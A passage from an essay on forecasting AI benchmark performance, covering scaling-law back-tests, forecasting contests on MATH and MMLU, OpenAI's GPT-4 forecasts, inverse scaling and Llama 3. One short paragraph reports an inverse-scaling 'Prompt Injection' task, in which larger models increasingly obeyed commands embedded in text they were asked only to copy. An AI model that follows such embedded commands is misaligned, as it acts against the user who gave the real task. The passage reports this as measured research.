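One version shows the model a solution with some of the words hidden. Another shows only the beginning. A third has a stronger model, which can see the whole solution, influence the choice of each token. In every version the experimenters can vary the amount of help, H. They fit a single S-curve to all the results:

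accuracy = F or S(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂ H + β₃), whichever is larger

Here C is training compute, F is a floor for models that are only guessing, and S is an S-curve whose upper and lower limits are also fitted. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark. The formula treats help and compute as interchangeable at a fixed rate. A similar regularity underlies Jones's Hex experiments, which used smaller boards to make the game easier.

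The main test ran the Delphi models, a series trained with between 3×10^18 and 10^23 FLOP, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Without seeing any of the solution, models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP got at most about 2% right. When shown half the words of the solution, even a model trained with 9×10^18 FLOP scored above 7%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used help from the stronger model to predict the score at 10^23 FLOP, fitting only Delphi models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP. Their prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced its error to 12 points.

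They also tested several families of finished models on contest mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Across all the tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Some of the forecasts without hints were far off. In one case, the standard curve was fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, which scored close to zero on the contest problems. It predicted nearly 100% for a model that got 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

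These results weaken Wei and colleagues' claim that smaller models can't reveal a coming jump. The small Delphi models contained useful information about how the largest would do, but their ordinary scores didn't show it. The large models already existed, however, so this too was a back-test. Of the five families, only Delphi was built as a series with a single data recipe.

The method can also require training many extra models to work well. In the Delphi test, van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the scores of three models at every level of compute below 10^23 FLOP, and they had to train 20 of these models themselves. They fitted forecasts to progressively more of the series, and the average error across these forecasts was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when they used only one of the original models at each level.

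## MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad: forecasts from 2021 and 2022 scored

People registered forecasts for two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, before the results were known, whereas the back-tests of scaling methods all used models with known scores. The forecasts had probabilities, deadlines and prize money. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley who helped create both tests, commissioned the first set in 2021, and a larger tournament followed in 2022. On both benchmarks, developers made much more progress in the first year than forecasters expected, and most of the unexpected progress did not come from a large increase in training compute.

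### The two tests

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a sign that forbids salesmen and drives up to a house, and an explosive charge under the driveway injures him. The model has to choose the right one of four answers about whether he can recover damages. (He can, despite the sign.)

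Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, and people hired online scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts answering questions in their own fields would score about 90%. Of the four sizes of GPT-3 tested, the three smaller ones scored between 24.9% and 26.0% and the largest scored 43.9%, so MMLU scores also jumped abruptly at first.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, sorted into five levels of difficulty. In an example from the paper, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the model must count the different pairs he could choose. The answer is 7, because he could choose two yellows or any of six pairs of different colors. A model has to produce the answer itself and gets credit only for an exact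 match.

Six university students each tried 20 of the problems in an hour, without a calculator. A computer science PhD student who didn't much like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. These scores may exaggerate the difficulty. A commenter on *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 Planned Obsolescence blog post about these forecasts, looked through the dataset and thought many of the problems, perhaps most, were routine. The commenter suspected that the students had mainly run out of time.

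### A forecast from model size alone

The MATH paper contains its own forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on the problems. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. They calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% if the score kept rising linearly with the logarithm of parameter count.

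Increasing the parameter count 15-fold added 1.5 percentage points on MATH, so a tenfold increase adds 1.5 / log10(15), or about 1.3 points. At that rate, getting from 6.9% to 40% takes 26 tenfold increases, which would take a model with 1.5×10^9 parameters to about 10^35. GPT-3 has fewer than 2×10^11. Hendrycks and colleagues called such a model impractical and concluded that real progress on MATH would probably need new algorithms.

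They made this forecast conditional on the trend continuing, and they were right that size alone would not be enough. But the trend was a weak basis for a forecast because it came from four small models that all scored in single digits. The test gave no partial credit, so one would expect scores to stay nearly flat at first and then rise along an S-curve.

The MATH paper's experiments showed that scores depended on training data as well as model size. After extra pretraining on a large collection of mathematics exercises that the paper introduced, the 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 5.4%. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, 130 times larger, scored 5.2% without that pretraining.

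Another experiment would have misled forecasters in 2021. When the largest GPT-2 model wrote out a full solution before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake led to errors in the rest of the solution. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that writing out solutions might help once models became more reliable, but the only measurement available at the time showed a lower score.

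### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, to predict the highest score any model would reach on MATH, MMLU and two computer vision tests by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each test had $5,000 in prizes. Hoffmann and colleagues, who reprint the MMLU forecasts, report 73 forecasters.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
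|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, and both vision results fell inside. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more only about one time in twenty.

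Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the forecasters, whose median prediction for 2025 was 52%. When he first saw that figure, he wrote that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have reached 50%. A model passed 50% three years before the forecast date.

The contest may have made the forecasts look worse than they were. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's interface limited how widely a forecaster could spread probability on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that a wider range might have covered the MMLU result, but that the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

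A separate forecast avoided both problems. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026, and their probability distribution could be any shape. The score a model reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

### How Minerva reached 50%

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They took the three sizes of PaLM, an existing Google model, and trained them further on web pages and scientific papers rich in mathematics. They kept the formulas, which the programs that cleaned earlier collections of web text had often removed.

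To test a model, they gave it four solved problems with full working, so that it would write out its own working before answering. They also tried majority voting, which means having the model solve each problem many times, with some randomness, and taking the most common final answer. The correct answer can win the vote even if the model reaches it in only a third of its attempts, because the wrong answers tend to be scattered over many values.

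| Parameters | PaLM | After training on mathematical text | With majority voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Training on mathematical text added about 25 points to the largest model's score, and voting added about 17. The effect of writing out the working is harder to isolate because PaLM apparently received the same prompt.

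The largest Minerva's additional training used 26 billion tokens on top of PaLM's 780 billion, which added only about 3% to the training compute. Voting used no training compute but multiplied inference compute by 64.

PaLM itself had used eight times GPT-3's compute, so one might still credit scale with the result. But the 8-billion-parameter Minerva, answering once, beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which is more than sixty times its size. The middle model allows a comparison at roughly fixed training compute. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM used about a ninth of the compute of the largest, and adding Minerva's extra training brings the total to about 3×10^23 FLOP, almost the same as GPT-3's. GPT-3 had scored 5.2% on MATH. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 27.6% with one attempt per problem and 43.4% with voting. (The testers had asked GPT-3 for answers without working, so elicitation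 explains some of the difference.)

Increasing model size helped more when the training data was suitable. Going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters added 7 points to PaLM's score and almost 20 to Minerva's. A line fitted to models with little mathematical training would have underestimated Minerva's gain, because the slope also depended on the data.

Lewkowycz and colleagues checked whether memorization could explain the scores. They searched the mathematical web pages for the 100 problems that the middle model had solved most consistently across attempts, and found none. They also rewrote 20 problems with new wording or new numbers, and the model did about as well as before.

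### MMLU, with and without more compute

Chinchilla had the best MMLU score in June 2022. It was smaller than Gopher, and DeepMind had trained it on more text with the same compute, about 5.8×10^23 FLOP.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues thought model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. They estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have about 67 billion parameters and be trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, and they built Chinchilla close to those figures.

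Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and lower in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Its average of 67.5% exceeded the Hypermind forecast of 63.4% for the following year.

Gopher beat the June 2022 forecast before Chinchilla, which usually gets the credit for this surprise. DeepMind published Gopher's score of 60.0% in December 2021, four months after the contest opened, against a forecast of 57.1%. Gopher used a little less than twice GPT-3's compute and scored 16 points more, but its training text also differed, so compute may explain only part of the gain. Chinchilla then added another 7.5 points with no increase in compute.

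### One paper, one day before the deadline

According to Planned Obsolescence, Google published Minerva on June 29, 2022, the day before the contest's deadline, and the best published score until then was about 7%. If Google had waited two more days, the official result would have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

This is a good objection to treating the 38-point gap as a measure of how fast the field was moving. Forecasters were predicting the best score published anywhere, which could stay flat for more than a year and then jump when one team made a serious attempt.

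The forecasts were too low even allowing for the timing of Minerva's release. The same forecasters gave medians of 21% for June 2023 and 31% for June 2024, and Minerva would have beaten both even if Google had released it almost two years later. OpenAI's davinci-002, an unspecialized model that was already publicly available, scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it, so it had passed the June 2022 forecast before anyone published the result. The MMLU miss did not depend on timing, since Gopher and Chinchilla had come out months earlier.

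If progress comes in jumps, a sensible forecast for MATH in 2021 would have given substantial probability both to almost no change and to a very large gain. The Hypermind forecasters instead thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20%. One commenter on the results recalled a precedent for a large gain on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction.

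### The second round

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the reasoning behind them, which came out of a one-hour meeting of his research group.

For MATH, the group listed ways to improve on Minerva and guessed how much each would add. Better methods than majority voting looked most promising. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva produced a correct solution with sound reasoning in 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, but voting picked the right answer on only 43%. The group also considered more training data, better prompts and a better balance between model size and data.

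They then checked the total against the trend. The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and would have reached 85% by June 2023 at that rate. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large initial gain, so they assumed the score would rise at 60% of its past rate, which gave 71%. Steinhardt then raised his median to 73% because Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had a median of 74%.

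For MMLU, the group noticed that Minerva was much better than Chinchilla at science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model with the strengths of both would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, over Chinchilla and score about 74% without any new ideas. Hypermind's median forecast for a year later was lower.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
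| Hypermind's median for June 2023 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus's median | 74% | Close to Steinhardt's |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, names Steinhardt and Metaculus as the best calibrated of the groups Steinhardt compared. That judgment is fair, but it rests on two questions that Steinhardt scored himself, and his MATH forecast wasn't independent of Metaculus's. Hypermind's median was only 5.5 points too low on MATH, but its MMLU forecast was far off for the second year running.

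An Open Philanthropy analysis of Metaculus's record cites a 2021 study of 64 AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect progress too soon rather than too late.

Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. The 69.6% on MATH came from OpenAI researchers who had fine-tuned GPT-4. He attributed about 18 points of the gain over Minerva as follows:

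- 8 points to fine-tuning the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions
- 5 points to a larger model
- 4 points to a better balance between size and data
- 2 points to more training data overall
- minus 1 point for less mathematical fine-tuning than Minerva had

These are guesses, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or its training data. If they are roughly right, 7 of the 18 points came from a larger model and more data, the two items that required more training compute.

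In 2022, the most promising source of improvement had seemed to be a better way than voting to choose among many attempts. The OpenAI researchers found one that added about 10 points, but the gain didn't count toward the official score because they had trained it on data that the contest's rules excluded. Steinhardt had also forgotten that a new model might have more pretraining data, or less specialized training, than the last one. His median was close partly because these errors offset one another.

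GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU with five examples in the prompt and no special training for the test. Steinhardt credited most of the gain to scale, as he had predicted. MMLU covers so many subjects that general improvements to a model raise the score, whereas work aimed at mathematics raised MATH scores substantially.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked many more questions. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

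By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
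| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but neither group put any of the four outcomes above 50%. The forecasting errors on the three benchmarks are not independent, because the same general models scored high on all three.

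The superforecasters may have been too pessimistic partly because they had not heard about Minerva. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt suspects that many of the experts, by contrast, had heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts substantially later in the tournament, but they were still too low.

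The forecasters may also have underestimated compute. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million, whereas Planned Obsolescence expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. We can't tell from the published probabilities whether their error came from underestimating compute, misjudging what a given amount of compute would achieve, or both.

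### The Olympiad

The Olympiad was the biggest surprise of the four. Its problems require original proofs, and the world's best young mathematicians spend about an hour and a half on each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level results. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* quotes OpenAI as saying that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI used general-purpose techniques and had not built the model for the Olympiad.

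Alexander Wei of OpenAI placed the result in a sequence of tests ordered by how long top humans need per problem: about 0.1 minutes for grade-school problems, 1 minute for MATH, 10 for the harder AIME contest and 100 for the Olympiad. These tenfold steps look regular in hindsight, but in 2022 the best model had only just reached 50% on MATH, by writing several short solutions to each problem and choosing the most common answer. The OpenAI model that competed in 2025 was a reasoning model, a kind of system that did not exist when the forecasters made their predictions.

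MATH had stopped being useful by then. OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, scored 98.2% on a representative sample of 500 problems, according to CodeSOTA's *Math benchmarks*. In July 2022, Metaculus's median forecast for 2025 was 88%, so even the crowd that did best in the second round was too cautious about that year.

### Forecasters against a straight line

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that these medians beat trend extrapolation.

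The finding is easy to misapply to AI because most of the 38 questions were about other things, including several on which progress was slower than people had hoped. For instance, the experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million. Many other questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules predict both well.

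The rules had mixed success on the AI benchmarks. A forecast of no change for June 2023 would have been about 19 points too low on both MATH and MMLU. Extending the MATH trend of 2.9 points a month would have given a forecast 15 points too high. MMLU scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and extending that trend from Chinchilla's score gives 82%, the same as Steinhardt's median and 4 points below the actual result. Extending the trend was more accurate on MMLU, where scores from many models had risen steadily, than on MATH, where the trend line was based on two points, one of them Minerva.

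## GPT-4: what was predicted before it was trained

The forecasters in the 2021 and 2022 contests had to guess both which models developers would build and what those models could do. OpenAI was in a much better position to forecast GPT-4 because it knew what it was building and had smaller models made the same way. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's release announcement of March 14, 2023, reports two successful forecasts, one of the model's loss and one of how often it would write correct programs.

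### The loss

A training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted a training method that behaved predictably at every size. The company spent two years rebuilding its software and trained GPT-3.5 as a test run, which exposed some bugs.

OpenAI's technical report on the model gives the formula it fitted to the small models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

This is the usual scaling law, with an irreducible loss c and a negative exponent b. OpenAI trained the small models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run. If the outside estimate of about 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 is right, each small model used at most about 2×10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute.

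OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. The actual loss was almost exactly on the predicted curve, at about 1.2 bits per word. That is an impressive extrapolation, but no one can work out from the loss alone which programs the model can write.

### From loss to working programs

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. Each gives the name of a Python function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the function, and automatic tests check it. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass.

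OpenAI found that the pass rate approximately followed a power law once it took logarithms and averaged over a group of problems:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Both α and k are positive constants from the fit. Suppose the left side is 3 for a model with a thousandth of the planned compute, and shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in compute. It then falls from 3 to 2, 1.33 and 0.89, which correspond to geometric mean pass rates of 5%, 14%, 26% and 41%. The logarithmic measure is easier for a forecaster to extend than the pass rates, which rise unevenly, because it shrinks by the same fraction at each step.

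This quantity also avoids a problem that Schaeffer and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests, where the score depends on how much probability the model gives to particular wrong answers. A program passes or fails regardless of what else the model might have written.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one problem that a small model never solves would make its whole average minus infinity. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

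OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its published graph covers the third-easiest group, where a curve fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute predicted GPT-4's result very closely. OpenAI reports that the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. It doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that the formula predicts failures will eventually vanish, whereas a few badly worded problems or faulty tests would keep some failures in the results.

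OpenAI also saw performance on individual problems occasionally get worse with scale, so the regularity belongs to groups of problems.

OpenAI registered the HumanEval forecast internally before training finished, using only information available before training started. But OpenAI published the forecast together with the result, so outsiders can't tell whether it also made forecasts that failed. It also didn't publish an advance forecast for the results that attracted the most attention, such as a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%.

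### A trend that reversed

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict, and took its example from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, who organized the contest, describe it in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They received 99 entries and tested them on models trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Some of the models were private, so that entrants couldn't tailor a task to the quirks of one company's models. Eleven entries won $5,000 each. None won the larger prizes, which required stronger evidence that the failure would matter in the real world.

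In Hindsight Neglect, one of the winners, the model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet. The prompt begins with ten solved examples. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of earning $5. He plays and loses $900, and the given answer is that he made the wrong decision. In another, David has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of earning $250. He plays and wins, and the given answer is that he made the right decision.

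Then comes the question. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5. Did he make the right decision? The expected value of the bet is

0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70

so the answer is no, even though he won. But in all ten examples, the people who won had made good bets and the people who lost had made bad ones. A model could have learned from them that winning means the decision was right, and it would then answer yes.

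Small models scored at about chance. From about 10^22 FLOP, accuracy fell below chance, apparently because the models had become able to pick up the misleading pattern. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 got every question right. Any simple curve through the earlier results would have continued downward. A further decline was also plausible because larger models are generally better at picking up patterns in a prompt.

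GPT-4 may not be directly comparable with the earlier models in the series. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether the version OpenAI tested had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training, so its performance may not be due to scale alone.

Google's PaLM models provide cleaner evidence. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters on the eleven winning tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, improved throughout on one, and kept falling on four. When one solved example was added to the prompt, the trend on those four became flat or U-shaped, so even the direction of a scaling trend can depend on the prompt.

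Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor and so give the wrong answer, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the real task. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor is to report whether the person won. This explanation is reasonable, but they call it speculative and did not test it. Forecasters also couldn't have used it to predict how much compute a model needs to ignore the distractor.

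Some recoveries were only partial. On four of the six tasks, the largest PaLM still did worse than a much smaller one. GPT-4's results were also mixed. It did very well on Modus Tollens, a test of a simple logical inference, but the correct answer to every question in that test is "yes", so a model that tends to answer "yes" would also score well. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. A typical Memo Trap prompt asks for a quotation that ends in "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow", but models tend to finish it with the usual "fonder".

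An improving trend can also reverse. Prompt Injection tests whether a model will copy a sentence without obeying a command inside it. Models improved at this until about 10^21 FLOP, then got worse as they became better at following instructions, including those they were supposed to ignore. A forecaster who had tested only the smaller models would have expected continued improvement.

### A forecast from outside OpenAI

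In February 2023, a month before the release, the forum post *GPT-4 Predictions* tried to work out GPT-4's abilities from public information. The reasoning went in four steps:

1. OpenAI would use 2,000 to 15,000 Nvidia A100 chips for one to six months. The median estimate of training compute was 5.6×10^24 FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's.
2. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3. The post therefore assumed 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's scaling law suggested about 4 trillion training tokens.
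3. DeepMind's formula gave a loss of 1.87 for a model of that size trained on that much text.
4. A straight line through the losses and MMLU scores of five earlier models gave a score of 79% at that loss.

The same author scored the forecasts in *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*. The table also includes two questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, written by a Manifold employee, reviews both questions.

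| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.6×10^24 FLOP | About 2.2×10^25 FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate) |
| Parameters | 175 billion | Not published |
| MMLU | 79% | 86.4% |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Longest input | 8,192 tokens | 8,192, or 32,768 in a second version |
| Can people tell its writing from a person's? | No better than chance | No measurement at the time of the review |
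| Is Bing's new chatbot GPT-4? (Manifold) | 50–60% | Yes |
| Will GPT-4 solve the Monty Fall problem? (Manifold) | Increasingly likely | No |

The retrospective calls the MMLU forecast fairly accurate because 79% is within about 8% of the true score. A commenter objected that the forecast predicted 50% more errors than GPT-4 made, with about 20.6% of answers wrong instead of 13.6%. Comparing error rates is better for scores approaching 100%, where a gain of a few points can remove a large share of the remaining errors.

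Most of the MMLU error seems to have come from the compute estimate, which was about four times too low. With 2.2×10^25 FLOP and twenty tokens per parameter, the same formula gives a loss of 1.83. On the post's straight line, that loss corresponds to an MMLU score of about 87%, almost exactly what GPT-4 achieved.

The close agreement is partly luck. The line misses GPT-3's score by about nine points, and it would reach 100% at a loss of 1.77, so it couldn't have stayed accurate for much longer. Still, the author's main mistake was in predicting how much compute OpenAI would buy rather than what that compute would achieve.

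The loss forecast is harder to check. The retrospective converts the 1.2 bits per word on OpenAI's code into 1.73 natural-log units. The correct figure is 0.83, and loss on code isn't comparable with loss on general text. The author instead estimated a loss of 1.85 from GPT-4's MMLU score, using the same five models. This estimate is circular because it assumes the relationship between loss and MMLU score that the forecast was meant to test.

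The wrong forecast about images also came from Altman, who had told an online meetup that GPT-4 would handle only text. Predictions of the release date also depended on OpenAI's plans. On Metaculus' *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?*, the median of 37 forecasters was nearly seven months too early, at August 2022. According to the retrospective, OpenAI finished training the model that month.

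### The Monty Fall market

Manifold's clearest failure was about a single puzzle, the Monty Fall problem, whose wording appears in a later market, *Will GPT-5 get the Monty Fall problem correct?* A game-show contestant chooses door 1 of three. One door hides a car, and the other two hide goats. The host, who doesn't know where the car is, trips and accidentally opens door 3, revealing a goat. Should the contestant switch to door 2?

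Switching makes no difference. The accident would have revealed a goat whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so the car is equally likely to be behind either. In the Monty Hall problem, by contrast, the host knows where the car is and deliberately reveals a goat, so switching wins two times in three.

Traders became steadily more confident that GPT-4 would get this right, partly because Bing's chatbot had done so in its "precise" mode. GPT-4 then got it wrong, with users reporting no correct answers in one set of seven attempts and another of ten.

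The traders' evidence was better than it looked, because Bing's chatbot turned out to be running on GPT-4. The same model could evidently solve the puzzle in one product and fail in another. One commenter got the right answer every time by asking GPT-4 whether it was sure and taking the second reply. So the traders were largely right that the model could solve the puzzle, but they wrongly expected it to do so when simply asked.

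Before GPT-4's release, the writer nostalgebraist warned about predictions for individual abilities in *gpt-4 prediction*, arguing that abilities appear in an order that has little to do with how hard they seem to people. GPT-3 needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to translate well, and neither it nor ChatGPT could understand Morse code. The essay's main prediction, that GPT-4 wouldn't be very useful, was wrong. OpenAI was already using GPT-4 for customer support, sales and programming when it announced the model. But the argument about order fits GPT-4's ability to pass a bar exam and its failure on a variation of a famous puzzle.

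### Llama 3: a second developer's forecast

Meta used an approach similar to OpenAI's for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast of its score on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Meta first trained models using between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and fitted a line relating compute to the log-likelihood of the correct answers. It then fitted an S-curve relating log-likelihood to accuracy.

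Training the large model took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the compute of the largest model in the first step. Meta reports that the forecast was only slightly too low.

The second step required much less extrapolation because Meta included its older Llama 2 models in the S-curve, and the largest of those had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. The Llama 2 models had different training data and a different tokenizer, so the fit also relied on likelihood and accuracy being related in much the same way across both generations.

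The large model's high score on ARC Challenge, 96.9% after post-training, probably helped the forecast too. An S-curve is nearly flat at that height, so an error in the predicted likelihood changes the predicted accuracy very little. The Allen Institute used its ladder of small models to predict a score in the steep middle of the curve on the same benchmark, and its forecast was 11 points too low.

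ARC Challenge can be difficult to forecast even within one training run. Patel and colleagues extrapolated the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from earlier points in its training. An exponential curve based on loss was typically off by 13 percentage points, and an S-curve by 7. On ARC Easy, the same exponential was off by only 0.1 points. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits S-curves to scores on both tests for one family of models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, but a good fit to existing scores is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast.

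### What the successful forecasts share

OpenAI and Meta were each forecasting their own model, so they knew the planned compute and could train smaller models with nearly the same recipe. *GPT-4 Predictions* relied on a guess at the compute, which was off by a factor of four. Both companies also reported results for tasks on which their small models already had some measurable success.

Those advantages don't guarantee a good forecast. The Allen Institute had all of them and still made an inaccurate forecast for ARC Challenge, and extrapolating from OpenAI's own series of models would have predicted the wrong direction of change on Hindsight Neglect. The method is also weakest for abilities that small models lack, where a warning would be most useful. The formula can't use a problem that a small model never solves, and OpenAI left the 15 hardest HumanEval problems out of its groups.

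## Models with equal pretraining and unequal ability

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance, and Meta forecast Llama 3's, from smaller models that differed from the large one in little except scale. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and developers began to put much more effort into what happens after pretraining. This raises the question of how much two models with the same pretraining can differ in ability, which neither company had to answer to make its forecast.

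### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the reasoning model o3 in April 2025. Their pretraining losses are 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127 and 149 on an index of general capability.

OpenAI's chief scientist measured the losses on a fixed set of the company's own code and published them in November 2026 (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared them with Anthropic's own index scores to argue that a limit on AI development should not rest on pretraining loss alone (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A Chinese report on Kaplan's post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the values in the first two columns below. The third column is a check that uses Epoch AI's public version of the index.

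| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

The losses are comparable only within one company, because each company used its own text and units. ("Claude 3.6" is an informal name for a later version of Claude 3.5.)

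Epoch AI built its index, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, because single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. No one test can therefore compare models released far apart. The index combines many tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing, which in its simplest form assumes

expected score of model m on benchmark b = S(k_b × (A_m − D_b))

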